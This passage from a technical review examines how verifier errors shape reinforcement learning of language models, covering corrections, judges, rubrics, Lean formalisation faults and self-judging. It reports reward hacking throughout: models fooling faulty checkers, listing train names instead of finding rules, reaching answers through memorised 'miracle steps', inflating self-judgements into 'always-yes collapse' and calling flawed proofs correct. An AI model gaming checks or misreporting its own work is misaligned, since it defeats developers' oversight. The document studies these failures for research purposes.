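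The result means that a rise in the model's accuracy is weak evidence that the verifier is good. Training with random rewards and testing on a benchmark newer than the model can show how much of the rise has other causes.

### Remedies and their costs

Huang and colleagues had an off-the-shelf judge review the rule checker's rejections, which improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar system, TinyV, which improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step 6% slower.

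A second judge can add false acceptances of its own. In the opening example, suppose the judge accepts every correct output that the verifier rejected, but also 1% of the wrong ones it rejected. Of all the model's outputs, 6% are then correct and accepted, and 1.93% are wrong and accepted, so the wrong share of p* rises from 20% to 24%. A second judge is better suited to prompts that the model often solves than to prompts that it rarely solves.

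If the verifier's false-positive rate f and false-negative rate g are known and its errors are random, the reward can be corrected to (v − f)/J, where v is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, and J = 1 − f − g. The corrected reward averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, an accepted output gets 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. Dividing by J magnifies the noise, more than threefold at J = 0.3. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction, so the correction has to be applied afterwards.

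Gupta and Joshi report that another version of the correction needs only the false rejection rate, which developers can estimate by sending about 10% of rejections to a small judge. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule reward. It failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and nobody had tested either version against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

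**Occasional exact checks.** Some tasks have an exact check that is too slow or expensive to run every time. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and the exact one. When they used the exact checker on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

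In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, fine-tuning a judge on outputs that had fooled it reduced the average number of false acceptances during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found outputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so the fine-tuning may need to be repeated as the policy changes.

Fixing a test suite removes errors at their source, and it can be cheap. The survey describes an audit that sampled 16 programs per task to predict which suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the worst 18 suites removed about half of the false acceptances. In another case, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But the repairs need checking too, because tests written by language models often reject correct programs.

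Counting a verifier's errors may not show which to repair first. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on every problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each. Removing the shared error eliminated as many false acceptances as removing all the specific ones, but it led to 98.7% accuracy rather than 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these cases, so a developer watching only the training reward would not have noticed which repair worked better.

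## What a correct verdict does not cover, and tasks without an exact checker

A verifier can be right about the property it tests and still accept unwanted outputs, because the property is too narrow. If the answer key gives 204, an answer checker correctly accepts a solution that ends in 204, even if the working is nonsense. Whether this counts as a false acceptance depends on what the developers mean by "correct". Gupta and Joshi count it as one if the reward should reflect valid reasoning.

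Better matching rules, a second judge or a cleaner answer key can reduce the number of wrong verdicts, but a checker that tests only the final answer will still accept nonsense that ends in the right number. To catch it, developers have to check something other than the answer.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Accepted outputs have the same relative proportions under p* as under the base model, including those with faulty derivations. Suppose 10% of the base model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 5% of the time. The verifier then accepts 13.5% of all attempts, made up of 9% with sound reasoning and 4.5% with faulty reasoning. Filtering raises the share of sound reasoning from 10% to 67%, but a third of the outputs under p* are still faulty, and even a perfect answer checker can't reduce that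 share.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a related result for GRPO. They assume that groups are large and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Sound attempts then have a positive average advantage (+2.24 in the example) and faulty ones a negative average (−0.25). They conclude that training makes sound reasoning steadily more common.

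The averages do not show that a faulty attempt with the right answer gets an advantage of +2.53, the same as a sound attempt. The conclusion can also fail if these lucky attempts are all the same stock response, because training can then favour that response over many rarer sound solutions, as it can with accepted errors.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about sound reasoning may not always hold. It can fail when a model remembers the answer and so doesn't need sound reasoning to reach it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on final answers alone. Some of its solutions jumped abruptly from a few confused steps to the right answer, and they call this jump a miracle step. They then made the model answer without any working and collected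 its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. If the model had picked 64 different answers to an AIME problem at random, they would have included the right one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think answers memorised in pretraining are a likely cause of miracle steps.

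There is also evidence that RLVR improves reasoning. Wen and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each chain several times. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as k grew, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 samples. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that test is newer than the base model's training data. The difference was small on MATH-500 and another competition set, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

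If the judge is right, lucky answers explain part of the base model's strong pass@k on AIME. But the judge also fails incomplete reasoning, so it may fail a terse solution from the base model and pass the same idea written out at length. The judge is also derived from a model trained with RLVR and may prefer that model's style. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated judgements reduce random errors but don't correct a consistent preference.

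Even in their own training run, a substantial fraction of the solutions to the easier training questions still contained flawed reasoning after 180 steps, although nearly all the answers were right. Few groups still contained both right and wrong answers, so GRPO had little means of removing the flaws.

Larger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems for which all of the small model's right answers came from faulty reasoning. On these problems, among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 gave faulty reasoning for 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini for 12 of its 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems.

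The direct remedy is to check the derivation. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in maths and engineering, includes solutions with correct results but flawed derivations to test whether verifiers notice the flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to score written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. At first, they rewarded it for matching human experts' scores, so it could earn full marks by giving a bad proof a low score for an invented reason, which is another case of a right answer from faulty reasoning. They then added a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. That model's average rating of the first model's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were as accurate as before.

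Shao and colleagues then used this verifier to train a model that writes proofs. With a large budget for revising its proofs, the model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's judgement. The researchers did not compare the model with one trained on final answers alone with the same budget, so the results show that rewarding proofs works but not how much it adds.

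### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks every step of a proof, so faulty reasoning can't pass. But it checks the proof against a formal statement, which someone has to translate from the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems. Automatic checks were run on 13 released versions of these sets, which contain about 10,000 problems, many of them repeated across versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect. Half of the 398 were unproved axioms in a single benchmark, so the totals don't give a general error rate.

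Some of the errors come from Lean's rules for numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula that is true on paper can therefore be false in Lean. Other translations leave out part of the problem, such as finding when two sides of an inequality are equal. An early version of one combinatorics problem had contradictory conditions, from which Lean can prove anything.

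A false statement has no valid proof, so Z is 0 and the prompt provides no training signal. If a statement's conditions contradict each other, the filtered target p* may consist mostly of useless proofs. Suppose the base model proves the intended theorem 1% of the time and exploits the contradiction 9% of the time. Then proofs that exploit the contradiction make up 90% of p*, although every verdict is correct.

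Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how such errors change test scores. They corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as stated. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. Both kinds of error can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel out in their effect on scores.

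A mistranslation can also make an open problem look solved. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a formal version of Erdős Problem 124. That version was weaker than the question Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until then.

Lean has also occasionally given wrong verdicts. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a proof that Lean's core had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. An update fixed it, but updating Lean cannot correct mistranslated statements. Language models can help people find those. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so people still have to review them.

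### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gives every train the correct label. The checker also accepts a plain list of the eastbound trains. The list reproduces the labels, so the verdict is correct, but the model hasn't found a rule.

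To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and tested the same output again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. The table shows results on the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Found a rule that survives renaming | Passed only with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% |
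| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

Some lists were phrased as rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, which it named individually.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR used the shortcut, but neither did two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR. OpenAI's training methods are not public either, so comparing models gives only weak evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with the simple checker and one with the renaming test. In the simple-checker run, the rewards given by the two tests began to diverge after about 250 steps. By step 500, the simple checker's reward was about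 3.5 points higher than the renaming test's, on a scale of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

The renaming test removes lists of names from p*, but it still checks less than the task requires. A rule that described each eastbound train by its full set of colours and shapes would pass the test without capturing any pattern. Testing the rule on new trains would reject many such rules.

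### Properties the verifier ignores

Developers also care about properties such as clarity, length and honesty, which most verifiers don't check. Filtering can change these properties if they are correlated with passing the verifier. Suppose half of the base model's outputs are long, and the verifier accepts 60% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. Then 75% of the outputs in p* are long. Wen and colleagues explain the growing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs this way.

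Training can also move such properties further than p* does, because every accepted output gets the same reward. R1-Zero's answers became hard to read and mixed languages. According to *JudgeRLVR* (2026), many models trained mainly on final answers drift towards trial and error, with tentative branches and frequent self-correction.

The written reasoning can even lose its connection with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. If the probability hardly changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. They also tested whether a second model gave the same answer when shown only the reasoning as when shown both the reasoning and the question.

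Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 of them the reasoning had less influence on the answer after training, and on 17 it became less sufficient for a second model to reach the answer. On the puzzles where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The evidence therefore applies mainly to tasks that a model can learn to do without writing out its reasoning. When they added both measures to the reward, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed the same.

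An accurate model may not reliably report its own errors either. When Shao and colleagues prompted their model to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to label the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

### Thresholds and graded scores

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay, have no exact checker. Developers then replace the verdict v with a score r(y,x), often between 0 and 1. If they accept every output above a threshold and reject the rest, the verdict is binary again and the target is a filtered base model. If they use the score directly with a KL penalty, the target is the tilted distribution with r in place of v, which reweights the base model by exp(r/β) without removing any outputs.

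The table applies both approaches to the five-output example, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Target | Probabilities of the five outputs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 |
| Graded, β = 1 | 0.14, 0.28, 0.20, 0.21, 0.17 |
| Graded, β = 0.1 | 0.48, 0.39, 0.12, 0.01, 0.001 |
| Graded, β = 0.01 | 0.9999, 0.0001, and almost 0 for the rest |

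With graded scores, unlike a binary verdict, a small β leaves only the highest-scoring output in the target distribution, even if the next one is nearly as good. The model can therefore collapse to a single output even if training reaches the target exactly.

A small β also magnifies scoring errors. At β = 0.01, a score that is 0.05 too high multiplies an output's probability relative to the others by about 150. A large β avoids this, but at β = 1 the two worst outputs still have a combined probability of 38%.

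### Judges and rubrics

A model judge that returns yes or no gives a target filtered by its verdicts, including the wrong ones. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with such a judge on questions from many fields. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, rose from 59.8% to 65.9%.

For tasks without a single right answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of requirements that a judge checks one by one. The reward is often the share of requirements that the output meets, so it is graded. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft-SVeRL* on prompts with several instructions, such as a length limit or a banned word. Fixed rules can check these instructions exactly, so they could compare the rubric reward with an exact one. One language model wrote the checklists and another judged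 the outputs. After 500 steps of training with the rubric reward, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following such instructions, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the exact rules gave 88.9%.

Dash and colleagues also separated the effect of bad checklists from that of bad verdicts. The table shows IFEval scores after 200 steps with two judges of different sizes.

| What determined the reward | 20-billion-parameter judge | 120-billion-parameter judge |
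|---|---|---|
| Generated checklist, model judge | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| True requirements, model judge | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| True requirements, exact rules | 87.2% | 87.2% |

With the larger judge, replacing the generated checklist with the true requirements recovered 2.6 points, and replacing the judge with exact rules recovered another 0.6. On this task, errors in the checklist lowered the score more than errors by the judge. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem with medical rubrics. A weak judge wrongly credited a growing share of requirements during training, and a strong judge avoided this. But other judges who didn't see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

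Checking items separately can make the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), compared with up to 1/4 for a single yes-or-no judgement. But averaging also lets an output earn reward while failing a requirement, as other kinds of partial credit do.

Accepting only outputs that meet every requirement turns the score back into a filter, but the judge's errors then add up. The larger judge correctly marked 86% of the met requirements as met. With three independent requirements, it would accept 64% of the outputs that meet all three. That is still more than the 55% accepted when asking for one overall verdict.

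Rubrics can also check the reasoning on tasks that already have an answer key. Mang and colleagues wrote a rubric for each maths problem and trained a model to score whole solutions against it. Using this score as the reward cut miracle steps by 71% compared with rewarding final answers alone. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 samples rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Because the score is graded rather than binary, rewarding it makes faulty derivations less likely but does not rule them out.

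### The probability of a reference answer

Another approach needs a reference answer but no judge. The output y consists of reasoning c and an answer a. VeriFree, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, discards the model's own answer and rewards the reasoning with the probability that the policy would follow it with the reference answer a*:

r(c,x) = π(a*|x,c).

If the model would give the reference answer 30% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning, VeriFree gives that reasoning a reward of 0.3. An exact-match checker would return 1 for 30% of the sampled answers and 0 for the rest, which gives the same average reward but more noise. VeriFree also trains the model to produce the reference answer, with more weight when the reasoning already makes that answer likely.

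Although the reward is a number between 0 and 1, its expected value is the probability that the output ends in exactly the reference answer a*, just as with an exact-match checker. The target is therefore still filtered to outputs with that exact wording. If the reference answer is 8/5, the target excludes solutions that end in 1.6.

With Qwen3-8B, VeriFree scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.9% for the judge-based reward. With two smaller models, the difference was half a point or less. Zhou and colleagues used only reference answers shorter than seven tokens, for which exact wording is less of a problem.

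Longer answers can be worded in more ways, and one unlikely word makes the probability of the whole answer very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the average probability of the reference answer's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.006 and their average is 0.54. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only to 0.55.

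The average is more stable, but it is no longer the probability of a correct answer. Suppose the first of three tokens decides the answer and the other two follow from it. If their probabilities are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, the reward is 0.66, although the model gives the right answer only about 1% of the time. RLPR's target therefore differs from the exact-match filter. If the scores were fixed, the target would be the base model reweighted by exp(r/β), but the scores change as the policy changes.

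RLPR subtracts the reward that the reference answer would get without reasoning and sets negative results to zero. If the model has memorised the answer, reasoning adds little, so the reward is almost zero. This should reduce the incentive for miracle steps.

Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% with RLPR and 52.6% with a rule-based checker. A similar model trained with a model judge averaged 52.0%, and VeriFree averaged 49.4%. Each method did well in its own developers' tests, so it is unclear which is better. Gupta and Joshi add that these rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that published scores depend on which grader the researchers use.

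### A model that checks itself

A model can also judge its own outputs, which removes the need for a separate judge. But the same weights then produce both the outputs and the verdicts, so training can raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". In their test, a model that judged itself without safeguards fell from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval in 400 steps.

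If the model accepts everything, Z is 1 and the filter removes nothing, so p* is the base model. Every output then gets the maximum reward, so the reward provides no information. Before that point, each update changes the verdicts and therefore the target.

To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on judgements with known labels and on its own most consistent verdicts. They added a penalty for "yes" votes on outputs that had failed the checklist as a whole. With eight votes per requirement, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain compared with the 84.0% that the large external judge gave after 200 steps. Using the initial model as the judge gave no improvement, so the labelled examples probably supplied information that the model lacked.

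In Shao and colleagues' system, a model writes a proof and then an assessment of it, and a separate verifier grades both. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model assesses it as worthless, and 0 if the model assesses it as complete. If the reward depended on the proof alone, an honest assessment of a worthless proof would not increase it.
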